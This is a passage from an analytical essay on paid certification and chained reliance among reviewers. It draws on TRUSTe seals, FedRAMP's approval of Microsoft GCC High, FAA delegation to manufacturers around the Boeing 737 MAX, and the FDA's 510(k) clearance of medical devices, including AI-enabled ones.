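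Edelman compared lists of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the sites' downloadable programs on separate virtual computers and checked for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of those with the TRUSTe seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of those without it.

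A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Edelman found the TRUSTe seal on about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites and 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal. After SiteAdvisor gave an email address to one certified site that promised free gifts, the address received 485 messages a week.

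The result held when Edelman allowed for how popular and how commercial the sites were, and when he looked only at sites with email forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. The problem also seems to have worsened over time. Of the 319 sites that TRUSTe certified as of January 1999, 2.2 percent later proved untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 it certified as of January 2006. Edelman suggests that visitors learned to trust the seal from its reputable early members, and that dubious sites then profited from this trust. But he had no data on how the sites behaved in earlier years, so he had to assume that they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

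In a blog post rejecting an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) called its process rigorous and wrote that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements can be true without contradicting Edelman. If bad sites were especially likely to apply, TRUSTe could have rejected some and improved the rest, and the certified sites could still have been worse than average. The study measures which sites had the seal and cannot show whether they would have behaved even worse without it.

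Another reason for caution is that only 50 certified sites failed the tests. SiteAdvisor also penalized behavior that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending huge amounts of email, so a site could fail the tests and still qualify for the seal. Edelman argues that visitors cared about such behavior even when TRUSTe allowed it. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Fees from certified companies cannot be the whole explanation, because a rival privacy seal, BBBOnLine, charged similar fees and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample, about 1 percent, were untrustworthy. That number is too small to rule out luck, but it doesn't show the pattern that Edelman found at TRUSTe. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, an American organization that handles complaints about businesses.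 It was also slow and small, and it later stopped taking new applicants. Edelman noted in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a summary of his research, that a certifier has little reason to write tough rules if it earns a fee for every approval and nothing for a rejection.

Cloud providers have less opportunity for this kind of selection, because federal agencies are supposed to use FedRAMP and cannot accept a competing certification instead. The nearest thing to an alternative was the Pentagon's "equivalency" route, which let Microsoft sell GCC High to defense contractors without FedRAMP's approval.

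### Ethics, reputation and the threat of losing accreditation

GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's system, in which companies pay their own assessors, creates no "inherent conflict of interest" for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. This is close to being true by definition, because an auditor who gives in to the client's interests is no longer meeting those expectations. It leaves open how many auditors meet them when they could lose a client by doing so. FedRAMP's back channel for assessors suggests that it had doubts about the arrangement too.

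The Gujarat results are also evidence against relying on professional ethics, because the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed. American cloud assessors may well be more scrupulous, and it would be surprising if they invented results on that scale, but they can be biased without deciding to lie. Sincerely believing that they are independent does little to prevent this. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors closely involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

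A better defense of having companies pay their own assessors is that assessors depend on their reputations. A certificate from a firm known for approving anything would be worth little, so good firms should be able to charge more. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy were paid more. They also expect reputation to matter more in markets with only a few large firms.

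Yet credit rating is such a market, and reputation did not keep its ratings sound. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake, as the inequality implies when *B* rises. Reputation also works only if buyers find out which assessors were wrong, and they may never find out when the system is opaque.

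Losing accreditation is a more direct threat, but certifiers rarely carry it out. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked two certifications in ten years, and that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change from a member. These figures concern certified sites rather than assessors, but they show the same reluctance to punish paying customers. In Gujarat the threat clearly did not work, because false reports were common for years while the regulator had the power to remove dishonest auditors. Elsewhere, a lack of revocations could mean that the threat alone is enough.

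FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan for not pressing Microsoft hard enough, which shows that a certifier can discipline an assessor without waiting for a breach. But such discipline has limits, because FedRAMP needed reviewers who had spent hundreds of hours on the product to reach that judgment. Kratos still stands by its recommendation.

### Whether public money would be better

The government could pay for the assessments or carry them out itself so that assessors don't depend on company money, but Gujarat had already had trouble with public inspection. The court created the private audits there in 1996 because the state's own inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. The regulator then gave most of the audit reports only a cursory look because it thought they were too inaccurate to use. Industry groups later asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that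 the regulator was not following up on them.

FedRAMP has the same weakness. Taxpayers fund its reviewers, so they had no client to lose by criticizing Microsoft, and they were much franker than the official assessments. But they could not keep up with demand even before the Trump administration cut the program's staff and budget. ProPublica points out that those cuts have made the government more dependent on assessors paid by the companies. Public assessors depend on budgets that politicians can cut, and they may face the same pressure as certifiers to avoid disrupting a product's users.

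Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons to move from a single government evaluator to competing laboratories. They object to letting manufacturers choose the laboratory freely, at least when other people have to rely on the result. The Gujarat experiment also kept private auditors, but changed who chose them, how they were paid and who checked their work. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative and say they rest on strong assumptions.

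Assigning assessors would be harder for a product like GCC High than for a textile plant. An auditor can sample a chimney on the first visit, but an assessor needs a long time to learn how a large suite of connected services works, and a new one each year would have to start over. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each client. The client still could not dismiss an assessor for a critical report, but over those years the two could grow close and the assessor might come to see the product as the client does.

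## How reliance on earlier reviews leaves no one vouching

A better-paid or better-chosen assessor would help less if later reviewers simply accepted its report. GCC High went through three reviews, by an assessor, the Justice Department and FedRAMP. Three reviews may give less protection than they seem to, because a reviewer who knows that others have already approved a product may examine little of it.

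In chained reliance, each body treats another's approval as evidence that a product is sound, so one thin review can support many decisions.

### Three signatures on one diagram

Suppose the payroll company gives its assessor a diagram showing 40 encrypted connections between its servers. A forty-first, which an engineer added years ago and forgot, sends payroll files unencrypted. The assessor tests the 40 connections on the diagram and finds nothing wrong. The sponsoring agency reads the assessor's report and signs. FedRAMP's reviewers confirm that the diagram, the report and the agency's letter agree. All three organizations have approved the service without looking for connections missing from the diagram.

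As an invented example, suppose 10 percent of services have such a connection, and a reviewer who searches the running system finds it 70 percent of the time. If all three organizations searched independently, they would all miss it only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and about 0.3 percent of approved services would have one. If only the assessor searched and the others read its report, that share would be 3.2 percent. If the assessor also relied on the company's diagram, it would be 10 percent, the same as before any review, though the file would contain three approvals in all three cases.

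Adding reviewers can make a miss more likely if each one relaxes because of the others. In this example, a single careful reviewer misses the connection 30 percent of the time. If three reviewers put in less effort and each miss it 70 percent of the time, all three miss it 34 percent of the time.

Other agencies then add their own approvals. In the case of GCC High, they took the Justice Department's authorization as a sign that the product met federal standards, and their approvals added no new evidence about its encryption.

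Still, some reliance on earlier reviews is sensible. Having 20 agencies test the same payroll service would be wasteful, and the twentieth test would probably find little new. Reliance can work if at least one reviewer examines the product itself and later reviewers can tell what that reviewer left out.

### What GAO found in the agencies' files

For its 2019 report, GAO read ten authorization packages at four agencies. These were the agencies' own files on systems that ran on cloud services FedRAMP had already approved. The agency and the cloud provider share responsibility for securing these systems. The provider may encrypt the stored files, for example, while the agency decides who gets an account. The agency therefore has to describe and test its own part.

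GAO checked the files against 24 important security controls. Nine of the ten security plans did not fully describe how the agency had carried out the controls it was responsible for, and only three of the ten assessment reports summarized all the test results that GAO looked for. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, had one of the worst gaps, with a report on one system that left out the results for 17 controls. For five of the ten systems, the agency had not prepared a letter authorizing the cloud service, and FedRAMP had received such letters for only three. Without these letters, FedRAMP may not know whom to warn when a provider has a security incident or loses its approval.

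These gaps were in records, so they do not show that the controls themselves were failing, and GAO cautioned that ten packages could not represent the whole government. The gaps also show little about how well agencies examined the providers' packages, which was the Justice Department's task with GCC High. GAO had only interviews on that question. Officials said that packages approved through FedRAMP varied in quality, as did the reviews behind them, and that some agencies had to do extra work as a result. They thought the Joint Authorization Board's reviews were more detailed than those under the agency route, which GCC High took.

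In GAO's survey, 22 of 23 agencies nevertheless called outside assessments beneficial, and officials said these eased their own reviews and let them authorize services faster. Reviewing a package closely was also inconvenient. FedRAMP gave agencies access for 30 days at a time, which one official considered too short for a proper review, although agencies could renew it by email. Nondisclosure agreements and download restrictions made it harder for agencies to share what they learned.

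### The legal presumption that a package is adequate

Congress strengthened this reliance in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022, while GCC High was still under review. Under *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, a section of the act in the U.S. Code, the security assessment in an authorized product's package "shall be presumed adequate" for an agency's own authorization. Agencies must also use the existing package as far as practicable.

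An agency can overcome the presumption. It remains responsible for protecting its information, and its head can add security requirements if there is a "demonstrable need" for them. An agency that finds a package "wholly or substantially deficient" must document its reasons.

The presumption covers the assessment rather than the product, so an agency could accept that an assessor examined the payroll service properly, read that some files travel unencrypted, and refuse to use it. But an agency that considers the assessment itself inadequate now has to explain why.

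FedRAMP's own reviewers had found the package for GCC High inadequate, but once FedRAMP authorized the product, other agencies had to presume the package was adequate unless they could justify doing otherwise. Agencies that read FedRAMP's cover report would find some reasons to do so.

In a May 2026 preview of its agency rules, FedRAMP (2026) proposed that agencies notify it whenever they ask a certified provider for material beyond what FedRAMP requires. Requests for clarification would not need a notice. The notices might help FedRAMP learn what its packages lack, but they would also make asking for evidence slightly more trouble than accepting the existing package. The presumption of adequacy will expire in December 2027 unless Congress extends it.

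### Who should judge

Bergin, Microsoft's liaison, argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessors it had approved. The argument has some merit, because a provider that pays a recognized firm for a long assessment should be able to expect the result to count.

But a competent firm can still base a report on too little evidence. If the FedRAMP reviewer's account of the assessors' private warnings is right, Bergin was asking FedRAMP to accept a conclusion that the assessors doubted. Kratos denies this. FedRAMP could settle such a question only by looking at the evidence, a job Bergin said it should leave to others.

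OMB's July 2024 memo M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024), took nearly the opposite view. It told FedRAMP to validate providers' claims and allowed the program to have experts attack a service as hackers would. It also had each agency's officials decide what risk was acceptable for that agency, while FedRAMP's director decided what risk was acceptable in anything called a FedRAMP authorization. FedRAMP's director therefore had to say yes or no first, and an agency could still say no afterward.

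That was a demanding job for a small office, and other parts of the memo made it harder. Young wanted the Marketplace to expand and offer agencies "many thousands" of cloud services, and told FedRAMP to accept some outside certifications in place of new assessments. She extended the presumption of adequacy to approvals based on those certifications, and to certified services that providers build into other products. If the payroll service stores its files on another company's certified service, a reviewer should presume that the storage service's assessment is adequate too.

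In 2026, GSA took the position that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough," which is hard to reconcile with the memo. Eric Mill, who helped write it, told ProPublica that the public doesn't expect FedRAMP to call itself "just a paper-pusher" after a security failure.

The change seems to have begun before the Trump administration's cuts. According to FedRAMP (2025), clearing a backlog of applications had become the program's overriding priority by December 2024. Its board allowed the final review to focus on whether agencies had the information they needed, instead of "FedRAMP trying to eliminate all risk." FedRAMP approved GCC High that same month. M-24-15 had asked the director to decide how much risk was acceptable, not to eliminate all of it, but the new approach left that decision to the agencies.

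FedRAMP has not rejected the memo, M-24-15. It writes in an introduction to the text on its website that the memo created a new program with the same name and "an entirely different set of authority and responsibilities". One of those responsibilities was to validate providers' claims.

### The Consolidated Rules for 2026

In June 2026 FedRAMP replaced much of its scattered guidance with a single set of requirements, the Consolidated Rules for 2026. The rules took effect on July 4 for new applicants under 20x, FedRAMP's newer route. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives January 1, 2027, as the date they become mandatory for everyone.

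Under these rules, a service receives a "certification" instead of an "authorization." FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that far too many people, inside and outside government, thought a FedRAMP authorization meant the whole government had accepted the risk. The new word also fits the law, which defines the approval as a certification that a service "has completed a FedRAMP authorization process." Under that definition, the certificate confirms that the provider completed the process but not how secure the service is.

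Four classes replace FedRAMP's old low, moderate and high impact levels. Classes B, C and D correspond to the old levels, and A is a new class for providers that plan to move up later, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

Class A certification openly relies on earlier reviews. A provider can qualify with a recent outside review, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over a period of time. Under the certification rules (FedRAMP, 2026), a new assessment by a FedRAMP-recognized firm is optional for Class A, but the other three classes require one from the past three months. The January proposal behind this approach said the approach would let agencies quickly try out services for low-risk uses (FedRAMP, 2026). That trade-off is reasonable if agencies know what "A"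 means and keep sensitive records out of such services.

For the higher classes, FedRAMP has tried to make assessors look beyond the provider's documents. Its guidance separates verification (checking that the provider did what it documented) from validation (checking that this produces the intended result). An assessor might verify the payroll company's encryption by confirming that it is switched on where the documents say it is, and validate it by capturing traffic and finding no readable files. FedRAMP tells assessors to inspect the operating service because documentation cannot prove that a measure exists or works. An assessor who does this thoroughly might find the forty-first connection.

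Assessors must also report where a security measure failed, "lacked support, or remained disputed." The provider keeps these summaries in its own records, and the assessor has to check that the provider has not changed their meaning.

However, assessors no longer recommend for or against certification when FedRAMP does the official assessment. The assessors' version of FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* keeps full recommendations only for the older route, in which an agency sponsors the product. FedRAMP will stop taking new applications through that route in June 2027.

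The same guidance bans "ghost rules," requirements that don't appear in writing on FedRAMP's website. This answers Bergin's complaint about missing standards, but it may also discourage assessors from pursuing good questions that the written requirements don't cover. Providers also have more discretion. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, another law firm's summary, notes that they are largely expected to define and justify their own security methods. FedRAMP no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive enough to need government-approved encryption. Providers document where they use it, and agencies decide whether that is enough.

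### An honest label or a missing decision

These changes may simply make the certificate more honest. An overall recommendation reduces hundreds of findings to a yes or no, written by a firm that may want the client's next contract. Without one, the assessor has less to slant and the agency has more reason to read the findings. A gap in encryption may also be tolerable for one agency's public events calendar but unacceptable for another's court records, and an office of about two dozen people cannot judge every use of every product. It might be able to confirm that the information is complete and that someone has checked it.

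The new reports could also have helped with GCC High. If its assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, did have the doubts that the FedRAMP reviewer described, they would have had to record which claims "lacked support," where other agencies could read it.

On the less favorable interpretation, nobody who examines the product now has to decide whether it is secure enough. The assessor makes no recommendation, and GSA says the question is not FedRAMP's to answer. *Federal Agencies*, a FedRAMP guide to the program, also describes FedRAMP as "not an oversight or enforcement body" and leaves that work to OMB, inspectors general and GAO. An agency official still has to sign an authorization, but may never have examined the product and begins with a legal presumption that the assessment is adequate. ProPublica reported that agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews. If something goes wrong, FedRAMP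 and the official can each point to the other, since one issued a certificate and the other signed the authorization.

The second interpretation better fits the agencies that GAO examined. The first would be more convincing if agencies had the time and skill to use the findings, and if FedRAMP refused packages without them. New terms and better reports would not have prevented the approval of GCC High without a rule requiring refusal when evidence is insufficient. It is too early to know whether FedRAMP will apply such a rule to the services it now certifies, including AI products.

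### Judging the people instead of the machine

An evaluator who cannot judge a product can instead judge the people who made it. The sociologist John Downer believes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this with aircraft. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) begins with a seemingly simple test in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running jet engine at 200 knots. Critics wanted 250 knots, the speed limit at low altitude. The FAA replied that the slower bird puts more stress on the blades, but the pilots' association doubted this. The right speed depends on which part of the engine is most vulnerable, and experts have to judge that too.

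An aircraft goes through many such tests. Downer argues that the FAA could not make all these judgments well even with unlimited money, because they require a familiarity that engineers get only by working closely on the technology. So the FAA deputizes engineers who work for the manufacturer, and are mostly paid by it, to check designs and oversee tests on its behalf. The FAA had about 3 of these designees for every certification employee in 1980 and 11 in 1992. GAO concluded in 1993 that they were doing 90 to 95 percent of the regulatory work.

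The FAA is left to decide which engineers are competent and honest enough to trust, which Downer calls "second-order" regulation. This resembles Bergin's argument that FedRAMP should supervise its assessors and let them evaluate the products. However, the FAA's designees see the product more closely than an outside assessor does, and they have an even more obvious conflict of interest.

Defenders of the system reply that crashes badly hurt a manufacturer's business. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines canceled options to buy the DC-10, and its manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. Manufacturers stake their futures on new models, failing certification is very expensive, and an engineer who helped build a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge.

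Judging the people is most reasonable when outsiders cannot understand the product well enough, and when failures are public and costly to the company responsible. The certifier also has to know the people it trusts, hear from them when something is wrong, and be able to remove them. Cloud services meet these conditions less well than aircraft. A data breach can go unnoticed for months, and customers who depend on a service may stay even after a breach. The diagrams Amazon and Google supplied also suggest that outsiders can examine a large cloud service when its maker can describe it.

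Boeing's 737 MAX tested the FAA's version. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid such crashes, which led to a 20-month grounding in the United States and cost it billions of dollars. But it also wanted to compete with a new Airbus model and to spare airlines the expense of extra pilot simulator training.

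The FAA knew the people less well than Downer's account requires. By then it had let Boeing select the engineers who acted on the FAA's behalf, subject to FAA oversight. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later made public, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change.

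The crashes don't refute Downer's point that regulators depend on manufacturers' expertise, and airline travel had become extremely safe under this system. But an outsider could have understood the danger in MCAS. An FAA engineer who knew how the final version worked could have asked what would happen if the sensor failed. In December 2020, Congress kept the delegation system but required the FAA to approve each engineer a manufacturer selects for this work.

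## Medical devices cleared by resemblance to earlier devices

A certifier can also avoid judging a product from scratch by comparing it with one already in use. The FDA handles most of the medical devices it reviews this way, through 510(k) clearance. FedRAMP's reviewers could not vouch for GCC High because they lacked evidence, but an FDA reviewer can have a complete file, follow the law exactly and still be unable to vouch for a device's safety, because the law mostly requires the reviewer to judge how closely the device resembles an older one.

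### The 1976 law and its exceptions

Until 1976, companies could start selling medical devices in the United States without showing them to the FDA first. Congress changed this after several devices failed, as the Supreme Court described in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). One was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive introduced in 1970 that led to serious infections and a few deaths.

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and pacemakers in Class III. Before selling a new Class III device, a company had to give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device was safe and effective. This process, called premarket approval, usually requires a clinical trial.

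Congress made two exceptions to premarket approval. Patients already depended on existing devices, so those could stay on sale until the FDA required approval for them. This exception alone would have given their makers a monopoly while rivals waited for approval, so Congress also let companies sell new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones. A company using this second exception notifies the FDA under section 510(k) of the law, which gives the route its name.

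The first exception protected devices already in use and, like the conditional authorization of GCC High, relied on the certifier to review them later. By 1996 the FDA had not started that review for pacemakers or for most other devices from before 1976. Meanwhile, the second exception became the main way to market. A House report found in 1983 that nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 Class III devices introduced since 1976 had used it. Congress had intended it as a short-term measure, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA had requested.

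Companies preferred the 510(k) route because it was quick. According to figures given to Congress in 1987, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a premarket approval application and 20 hours reviewing a 510(k) notification. FedRAMP's 480 hours on GCC High fall between the two.

### How a reviewer decides that two devices are equivalent

Suppose a company has designed a pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein. The company first picks a predicate, the older device with which the FDA will compare the pump. The predicate can be a pump that the FDA cleared last year by comparing it with an earlier one, since predicates no longer have to date from before 1976.

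The reviewer checks that the two pumps have the same intended use, then compares their design, materials, power source and software. If these are the same, the new pump is substantially equivalent. If they differ, the reviewer decides whether the differences raise new kinds of safety questions. If they do, as they might for a pump that adjusts the dose by itself, the company needs another route to market. If they don't, the company has to show that its pump is as safe and effective as the predicate, usually with laboratory tests. Since 1990 the FDA has also been able to require a clinical study when it needs one to decide whether the pump meets that standard.

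A new kind of device with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. Otherwise it needs premarket approval.

Few devices fail the comparison. About 15 percent of the submissions that the FDA decided in fiscal 2005 to 2007 involved new technology, and the agency found 99.5 percent of those substantially equivalent. That figure excludes submissions that never reached a decision. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim 2012), a review of the evidence, includes a GAO count for 2003 to 2007 in which the FDA cleared 90 percent of 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices. Rates this high could mean that the FDA rubber-stamps submissions, or that companies know the test in advance and seldom submit a device that will fail it.

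### The pacemaker case

In October 1982 Medtronic told the FDA it planned to sell a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA found the lead substantially equivalent to older ones by the end of November. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with this lead in 1987. The pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause.

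When Lohr sued under Florida law, Medtronic argued that the FDA's decision amounted to a federal design requirement, so a state court could not hold the company to a different one. The Supreme Court rejected this argument. It agreed with the lower court that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety," and noted that nobody had formally reviewed the lead's design for safety or effectiveness under the 1976 law. In a 1982 letter, the FDA had warned Medtronic that its 510(k) finding did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device," and that advertising the device as approved would be illegal.

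Twelve years later, however, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval of a Medtronic catheter did bar state-law claims challenging the device's safety or effectiveness. So a patient may have a better chance of suing over a device that the FDA never vouched for than over one that it did. Lawsuits can make up for some of what a 510(k) review omits, but only after someone has been hurt.

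An Institute of Medicine committee reached a conclusion close to the court's, finding that the 510(k) process, with some exceptions, "is not intended to evaluate the safety and effectiveness of medical devices." The FDA had said the program's purpose was to ensure safety and effectiveness, but the committee could not find this purpose in the law. Nor had anyone systematically assessed the pre-1976 devices at the start of every chain. Expert panels had considered the risks of each type of device to assign it to a class, but had not examined individual products.

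The committee did not think the country faced a crisis of unsafe devices, and it did not claim that any particular cleared device was dangerous. It acknowledged that years of use in hospitals give some reason to trust the older ones. This experience supports the 510(k) route better than the paperwork does, provided that doctors notice and report failures. But the committee found the available reports too poor to support firm conclusions, and it recommended replacing the route, which Congress has not done.

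### Small differences along a chain of predicates

Even if the first device in a chain is good, later ones may not be. Suppose laboratory tests cannot reliably detect a 5 percent difference in the strength of surgical mesh, and each new mesh is 5 percent weaker than its predicate. Every comparison finds the two equivalent, but after seven generations the newest mesh has only 70 percent of the original's strength (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). Researchers call this predicate creep. Real changes can make devices better or worse, and many are improvements, but the FDA cannot determine from a series of pairwise comparisons whether the chain as a whole has improved or declined. Comparing each new mesh with the original as well would limit the drift.

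*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. Surgeons use these meshes to support weak tissue, for example when repairing a hernia. Companies usually cited one earlier device, or predicate, per mesh, but predicates had predicates of their own, and a typical new mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Of the 74 meshes with any information about their predicates, 52 could be traced to a device sold before 1976. The other 22 could be traced only to a device whose file named no predicate.

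Eleven of the ancestors had more than 100 descendants each, so a fault in one of them could have spread widely. Zargar and Carr looked up the evidence the FDA had published on each:

| Ancestors with more than 100 descendants | Evidence in the FDA's public files |
|---|---|
| 2 sold before 1976 | None |
| 6 cleared later, with no summary on file | None |
| 3 cleared later, with a summary on file | Laboratory tests mentioned without detailed results; no clinical data |

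One of the two oldest, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants. The table shows that a surgeon or a competing manufacturer could not have checked the evidence, though the FDA's reviewers may have seen more than the agency published.

Twelve of the 74 new meshes, or 16 percent, descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled because of flaws in design or materials. The new meshes did not necessarily have the same flaws, since their makers might have copied other features or corrected the problem. But the FDA's files list only a device's immediate predicates, and the recalled mesh was on average three generations back, so a reviewer could easily miss it.

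The FDA eventually required safety evidence for one group of meshes it had cleared through 510(k), those used to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs sag into the vagina. After reports of serious complications, it moved to put these meshes into Class III. In April 2019 it ordered the last two companies selling them for repairs through the vagina to stop, because the companies had not given reasonable assurance that the products were safe and effective.

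A device's chain of predecessors can also branch. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (2023), Lefkovich and Rothenberg mapped the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. The network contained 50 devices under 15 product codes, which the FDA uses to group similar devices. The devices included freezing probes, a motorized positioning system classed with operating tables, and a handheld dissector classed with surgical gauze. Each may have been a sensible comparison for one part of the robot, but they did not have to work together in a single machine controlled by software.

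The DePuy ASR XL artificial hip had a simpler form of this problem. Its maker compared three of its features with three different predicates, a practice called using split predicates. No clinical trial tested the combination before the hip went on sale, and the company later recalled it because it shed particles in patients' bodies. The robot's history is less clear, since Lefkovich and Rothenberg found signs of predicate creep but did not try to show that it had caused any malfunction.

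### Recalls among a recalled device's descendants

Two large studies from 2023 tested whether a device is more likely to be recalled if the earlier devices used to justify its clearance had been recalled. In a recall, the manufacturer corrects a product or removes it from the market. Recalls and devices are numbered in opposite directions, so Class I is the most serious kind of recall, with a high probability of injury or death, but the least risky kind of device.

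Kadakia and colleagues' *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that had gone through 510(k) and had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. The study identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of the 127 (44.1 percent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. That percentage is of limited use alone because it covers only recalled devices. In a more useful, forward-looking comparison, devices cleared on the basis of a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as devices in a matched comparison group (95 percent confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

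The FDA's rules allow a company to use a recalled device as a predicate. This can be reasonable, since the recall may have concerned a bad batch or a misprinted label, or the new device may be designed to fix the fault. The results suggest that not all cases are this harmless. However, some kinds of device, such as pumps that keep critically ill patients alive, may have serious recalls more often in every generation because any failure is dangerous. A manufacturer with poor quality control may also use its own earlier product as the predicate. In either case, the recalls of the old and new devices would have a common cause, and banning recalled predicates would prevent fewer failures than the figure of 6.4 implies.

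*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) covers a broader sample of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, with predicates extracted by software. By the end of 2020, 4,007 (11.4 percent) had a recall in one of the two more serious classes. Only about 6 percent of devices had cited a predicate with a recall still in progress. The 0.8 percent whose predicates had three or more such recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have a recall than devices whose predicates had none.

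Devices that cited more predicates also had more recalls, as one would expect if combining features from several sources is risky. Devices whose newest predicate was older had fewer recalls. This gives some support to the argument that use in hospitals is a kind of test, because faults in an older predicate have had longer to appear. Both differences were small, and the study was exploratory.

### Why fully reviewed devices have more recalls

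Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found more recalls among devices with full premarket approval than among those cleared through the 510(k) route. They had expected fewer, as one might if the 510(k) route let through many dangerous devices. They followed every device that entered the market by either route from 2008 to 2017, through the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
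|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

They found that a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first recall at any given moment, after adjusting for time on the market and medical specialty. For Class I recalls, the ratio was 7.3. Many earlier studies had made the 510(k) route look worse by counting recalls without considering that nearly all devices use it.

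But the two groups contain different kinds of device. Premarket approval is for Class III devices, many of which keep patients alive or stay inside their bodies, so a fault that would be minor in a wheelchair can be fatal. If full review had reduced the nine-year chance of a recall for such devices from 40 percent to 32, the study would still have found 32 percent for premarket approval and about 13 percent for 510(k), and its comparison would not have shown the benefit. To measure the benefit without this confounding, researchers would have to compare similar devices that took different routes.

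Two other differences have the same effect. The FDA more often requires studies and surveillance of high-risk devices after approval, so someone is more likely to find a fault. The agency also counts versions differently. A company can modify an approved device by filing a supplement, and any recall goes on the original device's record, but a major change to a 510(k) device requires a new notification, which creates a new entry. One of the 310 approved devices may therefore cover dozens of versions.

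This study is consistent with the finding on recalled predicates, which compared 510(k) devices only with one another. It also shows that going through the longer process does not guarantee that a device is safe. The evidence used in that process can be weak too. In one set of 123 studies that companies submitted to support premarket approval of heart and blood vessel devices, only 27 percent randomly assigned patients to treatments.

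Recalls are also a poor measure of how well reviewers do their job. One analysis in the review by Kramer and colleagues attributed about half of recalls to design deficiencies, which a reviewer might catch, and 29 percent to manufacturing problems, which often arise after the device has been reviewed. A recall may involve a handful of units or millions, and a harmful device that nobody reports has no recalls.

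### AI-enabled devices

Almost all medical AI reaches the American market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which clears devices based on their resemblance to earlier ones. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices as of September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96 percent) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. About three quarters are for radiology, and none uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or creates images.

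Comparing two AI programs is harder than comparing two meshes. Two programs that look for signs of stroke in brain scans have the same intended use and may have similar designs, but if one was trained on scans from newer machines, it may miss strokes in scans from older ones. A reviewer can detect this only by testing the program on suitable scans, and the best test is its performance on new patients.

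*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) sorted 950 devices by whether the FDA's public summary described a trial on new patients, a test on existing records or no clinical validation. Sixty of the devices (6.3 percent) accounted for 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43 percent came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for 510(k) devices generally.

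The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation as for those with it, after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. For example, if 4 percent of the validated devices were recalled, about 10 percent of the others would be. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices and had 92 percent of the recalls, and the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for their devices as for those of other companies.

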